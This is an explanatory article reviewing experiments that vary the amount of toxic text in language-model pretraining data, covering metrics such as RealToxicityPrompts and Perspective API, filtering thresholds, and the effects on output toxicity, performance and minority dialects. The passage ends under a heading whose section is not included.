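# Experiments that vary the amount of toxic text in language model pretraining

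## What these experiments vary and what they measure

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers train it in stages. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large text corpus, mostly web pages. The result is a base model, which can continue a piece of writing but has not been trained to follow instructions. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant.

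Web text contains insults, threats and slurs, and base models produce them. Several research groups have tested how much the models' output depends on such text in the pretraining data. They pretrain models from scratch on corpora that differ in how much hostile text they contain, or in whether that text has been labelled or rewritten, and then compare what the models write. Toxic text is rude, insulting, threatening or identity-attacking language. In practice, it is whatever text an automatic classifier scores highly, because hundreds of millions of documents are too many for people to read. The dose is the share of the pretraining text that is toxic, or that is of another kind the experiment varies.

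Developers usually filter a corpus for quality, then remove duplicates, then filter out toxic text, according to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023). Whether the last step is worth its drawbacks depends on how the amount of toxic text in the corpus affects the finished model.

### Why a text predictor picks up hostility

During pretraining, the model's penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose an opening occurs 100 times in the corpus and an insult follows it 4 times. If the model gives the insult probability q, and all other continuations are grouped together, its average penalty is −0.04 log q − 0.96 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.04. If q were 0, the penalty on the four occasions when the insult came next would be infinite. The penalty is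 calculated the same way for text the model should imitate and text it should only recognise. The best predictor therefore gives the insult a probability of 4 percent, and text sampled from it after that opening will contain the insult about that often.

Real models generalise from one context to others instead of keeping a table of openings. They also condition on all the preceding text, so a hostile opening can elicit what they learned from hostile text. The argument therefore supports a prediction about the direction of the effect, but not its size. Halving the amount of toxic text in pretraining might halve the toxic output, or a model trained on a little abuse might be nearly as fluent in it as a model trained on a lot.

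### How researchers score the output

Most of the studies rely on Perspective API, a free classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores short texts from 0 to 1. According to its product page, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. The classifier also offers separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks.

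Researchers disagree about what the score means, but neither reading below makes it a measure of severity. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, read it as a probability, so a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means that the classifier is more certain the text is toxic, not that the text is more toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a sample that was half toxic and half not, which resembles no real corpus.

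Jigsaw's Perspective API often both filters the training data and scores the model's output, so any kind of abuse it misses stays in the corpus and is also left out of the results. Jigsaw has also retrained it without version numbers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a standard set of prompts in February 2023 and found that the number counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, though the prompts were unchanged. Comparisons between models are still valid if one team scored them all at the same time, but absolute scores from different years are not comparable. Little time remains to rescore old outputs on a common scale, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

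Those prompts come from *RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They took 100,000 sentences from a corpus of web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective range. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long, as the prompt. About 22,000 prompts score 0.5 or more and count as toxic, while about 77,000 do not. The model being tested generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective API scores them all.

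Two numbers summarise the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. For example, if a test had four prompts with highest scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity would be (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.55. Two of the four prompts reached 0.5, so the toxicity probability would be 2 / 4 = 0.5. If the top score were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the expected maximum toxicity would drop to 0.475, but the toxicity probability would still be 0.5.

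Both numbers describe the worst of 25 attempts, so a toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that half of what the model writes is toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance p of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 1 − (1 − p)^25, and a value of 0.48 would correspond to a p of about 2.6 percent. The formula flattens out at high values, so halving p from 10 to 5 percent only lowers the toxicity probability from 0.93 to 0.72. This conversion is rough because real prompts differ in how provocative they are, but a modest fall in the metric can reflect a large fall in the rate of toxic text. Pozzobon and colleagues also report the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that are toxic, which avoids this problem. The two older metrics are still used, for instance in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026).

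RealToxicityPrompts leans towards overt abuse. *ToxiGen* (2022), a dataset by Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues, covers implicit abuse. It contains over 274,000 machine-generated sentences that mention 13 minority groups, with a balance of toxic and benign ones for each group. Some researchers prompt a model with these sentences and score the toxicity of its output. Others test whether the model can tell the toxic sentences from the benign ones. This ability, called toxicity identification, can improve even as the model's own output becomes more toxic. Studies of assistants often also measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

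### What the evidence of 2020 could show

To look for the source of the problem, Gehman and colleagues also scored the training corpus of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They found that 4.3 percent of its roughly 8 million documents were toxic at the 0.5 threshold. At least 63,000 of the documents that the corpus shares with an open replica had circulated on Reddit communities that the site later banned or quarantined. OpenAI had already used a blocklist to exclude some offensive communities.

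They then had five models each write 10,000 passages without a prompt. Every model produced a passage with a toxicity score above 0.5 within its first 100, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. The ranking seemed to reflect the training data. GPT-1, whose corpus of books scored high for toxicity, reached high scores fastest, and CTRL, when set to write in the style of Wikipedia, was clearly the least toxic.

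That is suggestive, but a comparison of released models can't show much more. The five models ranged from 117 million to 175 billion parameters, and their corpora differed in size and subject matter as well as toxicity. With so few models, any of these differences could explain the ranking. The ranking also did not hold up well when the models were given prompts. On non-toxic prompts, the Wikipedia setting had a toxicity probability of 0.44, compared with 0.48 for GPT-2.

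A similar comparison by Welbl and colleagues has the same weakness. Their model was trained on C4, a 2019 snapshot of the web filtered for well-formed English, in which 0.6 percent of documents are toxic. Its unprompted toxicity probability was 0.16, about half of GPT-2's 0.33. But it was also more than ten times the size of the GPT-2 model they used, and the two models scored almost the same when given prompts, whether toxic or not.

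Gehman and colleagues ran one intervention, in which they continued pretraining GPT-2 on about 150,000 more documents from either the most toxic or the least toxic 2 percent of a web corpus. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability rose from 0.48 to 0.77 after training on the most toxic documents and fell to 0.23 after training on the least toxic. So the last data a model is trained on can make its output much more or much less toxic. Both versions had already been trained on GPT-2's original corpus, though, so the experiment can't show what GPT-2 would have been like without the toxic 4.3 percent of that corpus.

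Isolating the effect of toxic text requires pretraining at least two models that have the same architecture, size and training procedure and differ only in their corpus. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) argue that if the models are then fine-tuned identically, any systematic difference between them must come from pretraining. Models can also differ by chance because their starting weights are random. For this reason, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained every configuration twice in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, which is an improvement over a single run, though two runs are still few.

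### Four ways to change the corpus

The oldest intervention is to remove toxic documents. Researchers score each document for toxicity and discard those above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more, though how much more varies greatly between studies. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 this way. Longpre and colleagues filtered a version of C4 that still contained pages with obscene words, and the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection from 22 sources, including books, code, medical papers and forums.

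Li and colleagues started with C4 as their clean text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, until these made up a quarter of the corpus.

Labelling marks the toxic text but keeps it in the pretraining data, so the amount doesn't change. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tried both the raw toxicity score and a plain-language instruction as the mark. Others use a control token, a special symbol placed in front of the text. Pretraining on text with such tokens is called conditional training. The model learns both toxic and non-toxic writing, and the user requests non-toxic text by supplying the matching token at generation time.

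Rewriting a hostile passage means keeping what it says but changing how it says it. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to rephrase the toxic sentences in a small corpus, and dropped the few that it could not clean up.

### What else moves when the dose moves

Removing toxic documents is simple, but the results are hard to interpret. Suppose a corpus has 900 clean documents of 400 tokens each and 100 toxic documents of 1,000 tokens each. The dose of toxic text is 10 percent by document count but about 22 percent by token count, so readers need to know which figure a study reports. If 120 of the documents are excerpts from novels, and 60 of those are toxic, removing the toxic documents also removes half of the novel excerpts.

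Deleting all the toxic text also shrinks the corpus from 460,000 tokens to 360,000 and lowers the novels' share of the documents from 12 percent to under 7. If a model trained on the remaining text answers questions badly, the cause could be the loss of toxic text, the smaller corpus or the loss of fiction.

Real pretraining data somewhat resembles this example. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents were 2.5 times as long as others in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile, and that books were the most toxic part of the Pile. They acknowledge that their filtered models may have done worse at question answering because filtering left less data.

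One remedy is to replace the 100,000 removed tokens with clean text, ideally including enough novels to keep the mix of topics the same. The dose of toxic text then changes while the total amount of text and its topics do not. Another remedy is to keep the clean text fixed and add different amounts of toxic text. With 360,000 clean tokens, adding 40,000 toxic tokens makes a dose of 10 percent, and adding 90,000 makes 20 percent. No model loses any clean text, so a shortage of it cannot explain a bad result. A good result is harder to interpret, because models with a higher dose also train on more text in total. Li and colleagues chose this second design, and their corpora grow from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as the dose rises.

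A check that needs less compute is to remove the same amount of harmless text and compare the results. Trhlik and colleagues tried this on a corpus of about 100 million words, in which 3.39 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences markedly reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites, and slightly worsened its grammar and world knowledge. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. This is good evidence that bias fell because the removed text was toxic, while performance fell because the model had less text to train on. Rewriting the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced its own biases. The researchers used small BERT-style models and tested them for stereotypes, not for toxic output, so the finding applies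 to text generation only by analogy. The repeat runs they describe, with different random seeds, were for a separate experiment on gender balance.

### What "persists after fine-tuning" can mean

Few people now use a base model without post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts with the desired answers. Preference training often follows, commonly direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. An effect of the amount of toxic text in pretraining matters much less if these stages erase it. The claim that such an effect "persists" can mean three separate things.

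Some experiments test whether toxic output survives post-training. Researchers pretrain models on different amounts of toxic text, apply the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct preference optimization (DPO) to each, and measure toxicity again. Li and colleagues did this and hypothesized that toxicity might be easier to remove from models pretrained on more toxic data, so that these models could end up less toxic after post-training.

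It can also mean that toxicity disappears and then returns. To test for this, researchers take a model that behaves well after post-training, fine-tune it on something harmless such as arithmetic, and check whether it becomes toxic again. Even a model with a perfect score on the survival test could relapse in this way. Li and colleagues cite findings by other researchers that DPO bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic output without removing them, and that even fine-tuning with no bad intent can undo much of a model's safety training.

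It can also mean that correction works less well late than early. Testing this requires two models that receive the same corrective data, one during pretraining and the other afterwards. Gehman and colleagues came close to such a test when they continued GPT-2's pretraining on documents labeled toxic or non-toxic. Asking for non-toxic text then lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.44. They wondered whether a model can ever fully forget what it has read, but they had no model that had seen the labels from the start, so they could not determine whether the labels were weak or had just been introduced too late.

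## Removing toxic web pages at three thresholds: Welbl and colleagues, 2021

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind removed toxic web pages before training began, whereas Gehman and colleagues, in 2020, could only further train a model already pretrained on such pages. The 2021 paper by Welbl and colleagues used three levels of strictness and gave the first clear dose-response result from filtering.

Welbl and colleagues scored the 365 million documents of C4 for toxicity with Perspective API and built three smaller corpora by discarding every document that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85 percent of the documents, 0.1 kept 57 percent and 0.05 kept 22 percent. They then trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on each of these corpora and on all of C4. Each run lasted 300,000 steps of 256 text sequences and took about five days on 128 of Google's TPU cores. The models trained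 on smaller corpora therefore processed as much text as the others, but the text was less varied. The team saw no sign of overfitting.

These thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for moderating comments. Even the mildest filter removed the 0.6 percent of documents that score 0.5 or more, plus about another 14 percent of the corpus, which the classifier rated as probably harmless. If only documents scoring 0.5 or more count as toxic, all three filtered corpora contained no toxic documents and differed only in how much borderline text they kept.

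| Training corpus | Expected maximum toxicity: no prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability: no prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Threshold 0.2 (85% kept) | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Threshold 0.1 (57% kept) | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Threshold 0.05 (22% kept) | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

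With prompts, each stricter filter lowered both metrics. Without a prompt, the 0.1 model did slightly worse than the 0.2 model, and it did so again when the team allowed continuations of up to 100 tokens. The repeated result suggests that these two models really differ, but the team trained only one model per corpus, so the difference could still be due to chance.

The mildest filter produced more than half of the improvement. On non-toxic prompts, removing the first 15 percent of documents lowered the toxicity probability by 0.16, and removing another 63 percent lowered it by only 0.11 more. But this metric flattens out at high values. A rough conversion to the chance that a single continuation is toxic gives 7.8 percent for toxic prompts without filtering, 3.9 percent at a threshold of 0.2 and 2.1 percent at 0.05. For non-toxic prompts, the figures are 2.3, 1.3 and 0.7 percent. By this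 measure, the mildest filter roughly halved the rate of toxic text and the strictest roughly halved it again, but the strictest removed far more documents. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues tested finer thresholds.

The model trained on the most strictly filtered data, which excluded documents with toxicity scores above 0.05, still produced at least one toxic continuation for 41 percent of the toxic prompts. A long document can score low and still contain an abusive sentence, and a toxic prompt supplies hostile wording that the model can repeat. Human raters also found that some of the remaining text scored as toxic was not toxic.

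### Filtering the output as well

Welbl and colleagues compared training filters with two methods applied during text generation. The first, an output filter, generated up to four continuations and scored their toxicity with a separate classifier. It kept the first continuation that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The second, PPLM (plug and play language model), adjusts the model's internal activations before each token. It shifts them towards what a small toxicity classifier classifies as non-toxic, while limiting how far the model's predictions move from the original ones.

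The output filter alone reduced toxicity more than the strictest training filter. Applied to the model trained on all of C4, it cut the toxicity probability to 0.31 on toxic prompts and 0.05 on non-toxic ones. With PPLM alone, the probabilities were 0.76 and 0.25, so on toxic prompts it reduced toxicity less than the mildest training filter.

Combining methods reduced toxicity considerably. With the output filter in place, the mildest training filter lowered the toxicity probability for toxic prompts from 0.31 to 0.16, and the strictest lowered it to 0.08. Filtering the training data therefore prevented toxic text that the output filter would have let through. Adding PPLM to the strictest combination left the toxicity probability at 0.08 for toxic prompts and 0.01 for non-toxic ones, although expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.25. A developer able to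 generate several candidates could get much of the benefit with the mildest training filter, which keeps 85 percent of the corpus.

### Where human raters and the classifier parted

Perspective API had both filtered the data and scored the output, so the team used human raters as an independent check. They sampled 300 continuations from each setting, included extra continuations with high toxicity scores, and corrected for this in the averages. At least three of 49 raters judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. Agreement was only fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 across all the settings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Sarcasm, news about violence and quotations of abuse caused many of the disagreements.

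Average human ratings fell along with average classifier scores as the methods grew stronger. The reduction in toxicity was therefore real.

High Perspective API scores became much less reliable as detoxification got stronger. In their summary of the work, Welbl and colleagues reported that among continuations scoring above 0.75, the average human rating fell close to zero, while the classifier's average stayed at around 0.85. The rank correlation between human and classifier scores was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.30 for the strictest training filter and 0.17 when the output filter was added. PPLM on its own was an exception, with a correlation of 0.59.

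The rarity of toxic text explains much of the breakdown. Suppose a classifier flags every toxic passage and, by mistake, 1 percent of harmless ones. If 5 percent of the passages a model writes are toxic, about 84 percent of the flagged passages are toxic. If only 0.2 percent are toxic, about 17 percent of the flagged passages are, even though the classifier's error rates are the same.

The mistakes included a review of a Belgian-style ale, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95. Other mistakes reflected a known bias of toxicity classifiers. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unfiltered model's flagged continuations and in 30.2 percent of the most strictly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged about a third false positives, a third unclear and a third toxic. The last row of the table therefore probably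 understates how well filtering worked.

### The price in language modelling

Welbl and colleagues measured each model's loss, its average penalty per token, on held-out C4 documents. A higher loss means worse predictions. They compared the models trained on filtered data with a smaller, 417-million-parameter model trained on all of C4. They also used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context.

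| Model | Loss, all of C4 | Loss, documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss, documents scoring 0.5 or more | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, all of C4 | 2.37 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.2 | 2.42 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.1 | 2.48 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.05 | 2.66 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| 417M, all of C4 | 2.62 | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

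The two milder filters barely changed the loss on harmless documents, even though the second discarded 43 percent of the corpus. The loss rose mostly on toxic documents, where the strictest filter increased it by 0.90. This means that the model gave the correct next token, on a geometric average, about 41 percent of the probability it would otherwise have had. Making toxic text less probable is largely the purpose of a toxicity filter, but the strictest filter also made the model's internal representations somewhat less useful for detecting toxicity. The F1 score of a classifier built on them fell from 0.78 to 0.73, out of a maximum of 1.

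The fall in LAMBADA accuracy is harder to dismiss. The model trained with the strictest filter did worse than one less than a third of its size. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, which toxicity filters tend to remove, so the loss of novels may matter as much as the loss of variety in the training data. Separating the two causes would require a model trained on a random 22 percent of C4. Raters still found short continuations about as grammatical and comprehensible as they were without filtering.

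### The price for minority dialects and groups

Filtering made the models worse at predicting all text, but by different amounts. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412), and filtering raised it more for women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than those about European Americans and had the largest increase. The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety associated with white Americans. Filtering widened that gap too.

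Perspective API is a likely cause. It scored 27.9 percent of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of the White-aligned ones, so a filter based on it removes more of the dialect. The bias also distorts the toxicity scores of the models' output. When the model trained on the most strictly filtered data continued tweets, its toxicity probability was 0.22 for African American English and 0.14 for White-aligned English. Human raters found hardly any toxicity in either, though they saw only 100 samples per setting.

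A small difference in loss does not rule out a large bias. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most −(ln ε)/n. For example, a filter that accepts only one in 100 million texts about women can raise the loss per token on a 100-token document by at most 18.4/100, or about 0.18. That is close to the strictest training filter's effect on harmless C4 documents, yet the model would almost never write about women.

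The same side effect appears in methods that don't change pretraining. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four of them to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method, GeDi, steers the model with a second, smaller one. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and at GeDi's strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. The tweets in the two dialects were versions of each other, so a difference in topic cannot explain the gap.

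Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many truly toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect, or a mention of these minorities, as a sign of toxicity.

C4 had already lost much of this text before Welbl and colleagues filtered it, because its creators had dropped every page containing a word from a blocklist. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated that the blocklist removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. These estimates are rough because they rely on a dialect classifier. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had native speakers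 check C4 texts that the same classifier had labeled African American English, and the speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. Even so, most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English.

Some filters cause more unequal losses than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web text that named real people. C4's blocklist removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men, whereas Perspective API removed between 0.11 and 0.13 percent of mentions of every group. This suggests that light use of the classifier affects groups about equally, but it is little evidence about thresholds that discard 15 to 78 percent of a corpus.

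Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in how filters treat text about transgender people. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, C4's blocklist flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of mainly racist and misogynist slurs flagged 3.5 percent of the first group and 5.7 percent of the second. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure for flagged text in general may be lower.

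### Removing pages by the phrases they make likely

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) at the company Cohere used a language model instead of a toxicity classifier to choose which documents to delete. They wrote four short statements of hateful or hostile political views and appended each one to the opening of every document in a 366-gigabyte web corpus. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then calculated how likely each statement was as a continuation. If a hostile statement is a likely continuation of a page, the page probably expresses similar views. After applying a blocklist, the team removed documents for which the log-likelihood of any statement exceeded −4, which shrank the corpus by 3.7 percent.

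The method was imprecise. Colleagues who read a sample judged 9.43 percent of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66 percent of those kept. Another 5.86 percent of the proposed removals explained or opposed hateful views, and 83 percent were harmless. If those rates hold for the final cut, the method removed only about a third of the harmful documents.

Ngo and colleagues then trained models with 355 million parameters from scratch on differently filtered versions of the corpus and scored 5,000 generations from each with Perspective API. Perspective API would not have flagged most of the documents removed for their likelihood, so the filter and the grader were largely independent here.

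| Training data | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 67.99% |
| Blocklist only | 0.88 | 62.19% |
| Blocklist and a phrase about immigration | 0.77 | 68.00% |
| Blocklist and a phrase about racial inferiority | 0.83 | 67.10% |
| Blocklist and a phrase about anti-fascists | 0.84 | 68.82% |
| Blocklist and a phrase about social-justice activists | 0.75 | 69.13% |
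| Blocklist and all four phrases | 0.78 | 67.54% |

Filtering with each phrase lowered toxicity more than the blocklist did, but using all four did not give the lowest score. At the same cut-off, the full set removes every document that any single phrase removes, so it should have scored lowest if removing more text always reduced toxicity. The gap between 0.75 and 0.78 may only be noise. The LAMBADA column gives some reason to suspect this, because accuracy fell by almost six points after the blocklist and recovered when the team removed still more text, which is hard to explain by the data alone.

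The team also tested late filtering by training the blocklist-only model for another 30,000 steps on the phrase-filtered text, a twelfth of the original 360,000 steps. With all four phrases, its maximum toxicity was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the model trained on filtered text from the start. Late filtering also did worse for each single phrase, by 0.01 to 0.05. These consistent differences suggest a small advantage for filtering early, but the late models had far less training on the filtered text, so timing may not be the reason.

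## Removing toxic documents at five thresholds from two corpora: Longpre and colleagues, 2023

The mildest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried in 2021 discarded 15 percent of C4, so their results could not show the benefit of removing only the most toxic few percent. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues tested toxicity-score thresholds ranging from 0.95, which removed 2.3 percent of C4, to 0.3, which removed 39.2 percent. They applied the same thresholds to the Pile, a much more varied corpus.

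All the models discussed here have 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture. The team removed near-duplicate documents from both corpora, scored the rest with Perspective API, and pretrained one model for each threshold (0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3). They also tried a word-list filter based on C4's original blocklist. On C4 alone, they tested an inverse toxicity filter, which discarded the least toxic 7.8 percent of the data (documents scoring below 0.06).

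Each model trained for 88,064 steps, with 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens per step. Every model therefore processed about 185 billion tokens, regardless of the size of its corpus. The 2021 study also trained all its models on equal amounts of text.

The team measured toxic output in three ways, all on models without fine-tuning. The first two are the toxicity probabilities on the toxic and non-toxic prompts of RealToxicityPrompts. The third uses prompts that Google researchers had written to test their PaLM model. These prompts are built from templates that mention a gender, race or religion. Each model continued each prompt 50 times, and the score is the average share of continuations that Perspective API rated 0.5 or more.

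### How far toxic output fell

| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Share of kept data above 0.5 | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Composite change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes below 0.06) | 92.2% | 26.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 4.8% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 24.2% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 3.9% | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 22.4% | 84.3% | 41.9% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 20.1% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 3.1% | −9.0% |
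| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 11.7% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 2.4% | −23.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 0% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 1.8% | −35.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 0% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% | −52.1% |
| Word list | 78.6% | unknown | 74.7% | 31.8% | 2.3% | −25.6% |

The composite is the average of the three relative changes. At the 0.5 threshold, for example, the score on toxic prompts fell 22.9 percent, from 84.6 to 65.2. The score on non-toxic prompts fell 28.2 percent and the score on identity prompts fell 53.8 percent, so the composite fell 35.0 percent.

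This average mixes the two worst-of-25 scores from RealToxicityPrompts with the identity score, which is a plain rate. The first two can be roughly converted into rates with the same formula as before. Between no filter and the strictest filter, at the 0.3 threshold, the estimated chance that a single continuation is toxic falls from 7.2 to 3.1 percent on toxic prompts (a 56 percent drop) and from 2.1 to 0.9 percent on non-toxic prompts (59 percent). The rate on identity prompts falls by 69 percent. The strictest filter therefore probably cut the rate of toxic text by about three fifths, somewhat more than the drop in the average.

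Removing the most toxic 2.3 percent of C4 had no measurable effect, perhaps because plenty of toxic text remained. The share of the data scoring above 0.5 fell only from 24.2 to 22.4 percent, as calculated from the amounts removed at the different thresholds. A model trained on a corpus with no documents above 0.5 still had 65 percent of the original composite toxicity. Also removing documents that scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which the usual definition would not count as toxic, lowered this by another 17 points.

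The next table shows each additional fall in the composite divided by the additional share of data removed to produce it. Both are in percentage points of the original.

| Threshold lowered | C4: further data removed | C4: further fall | C4: fall per point removed | Pile: further data removed | Pile: further fall | Pile: fall per point removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter to 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
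| 0.95 to 0.9 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 to 0.7 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 to 0.5 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 15.0 | 17.1 | 1.1 | 20.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |

On both corpora, removing the text that scored between 0.9 and 0.95 reduced toxicity the most for the amount of data removed. Lowering the threshold further had less effect per point of data. On C4, the effect levelled off at about one point of toxicity per point of data. On the Pile, it kept shrinking, and the last step removed a fifth of the corpus but reduced toxicity by only 4.4 points, bringing the total reduction to 31.1 percent.

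Most of the difference between the corpora comes from the toxic prompts. At the 0.3 threshold, which kept about 60 percent of either corpus, the toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 55.0 percent for the C4 model and 78.5 percent for the Pile model. One possible reason is that documents in the Pile are on average 2.4 times as long as those in C4, and a single score describes a long document less well. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each input. If Longpre and colleagues submitted whole documents, a novel would have been kept or removed based on its opening paragraph. The Pile models' toxicity probability on toxic prompts also changed unevenly, falling to 80.4 percent at the 0.9 threshold, rising to 83.3 at 0.7, staying there at 0.5 and then falling again. With one model per threshold, differences of a few points may well be due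 to chance.

Two comparisons support the view that toxic text itself drives the overall trend. The word-list filter uses no classifier, yet it lowered the composite by 25.6 percent on C4 and 28.0 percent on the Pile, so the effect does not depend on using Perspective API both to filter the training data and to score the output. For the amount of data removed, the word list was less effective than the classifier on C4 and about as effective on the Pile. On C4 it removed 21.4 percent of the data, and a classifier threshold that removed as much would, by interpolation, have lowered toxicity by about 32 percent.

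The toxicity filter at 0.5 removed 19.3 percent of the Pile, and the composite fell by 26.7 percent. In a separate experiment, the team removed all the code and mathematics, which made up 19.1 percent of the Pile, and the composite rose by 0.6 percent, so the smaller amount of data does not by itself explain the fall.

These thresholds do not carry over to other studies. A quarter of the documents in this C4 scored above 0.5, whereas Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6 percent of those in theirs did. Their C4 excluded pages with blocklisted words, but that can explain only part of the difference, because even if every page the blocklist removes scored above 0.5, 3.6 percent of the remaining pages would too. Differences in how the teams scored long documents, or in the classifier itself, may explain the rest.

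### Removing the least toxic text

The inverse filter raised the composite by a surprisingly large 15.6 percent. It added no toxic text, but removing 7.8 percent of the corpus raised the share scoring above 0.5 from 24.2 to 26.2 percent. The 0.95 threshold changed that share by about as much in the other direction and had no effect. Very mild text may therefore do more than dilute the toxic text, perhaps by giving the model examples of how to continue calmly. The increase was mostly on non-toxic prompts and identity prompts, where a model has the most room to get worse. But this too is a single run, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the identity score overlap (4.8 ± 0.8 with the filter, 3.9 ± 0.7 without).

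Longpre and colleagues had content moderation in mind as a use for the filter. Moderation systems need to recognise abuse, and they expected a model trained on relatively more of it to recognise it better.

### The cost in recognising toxicity

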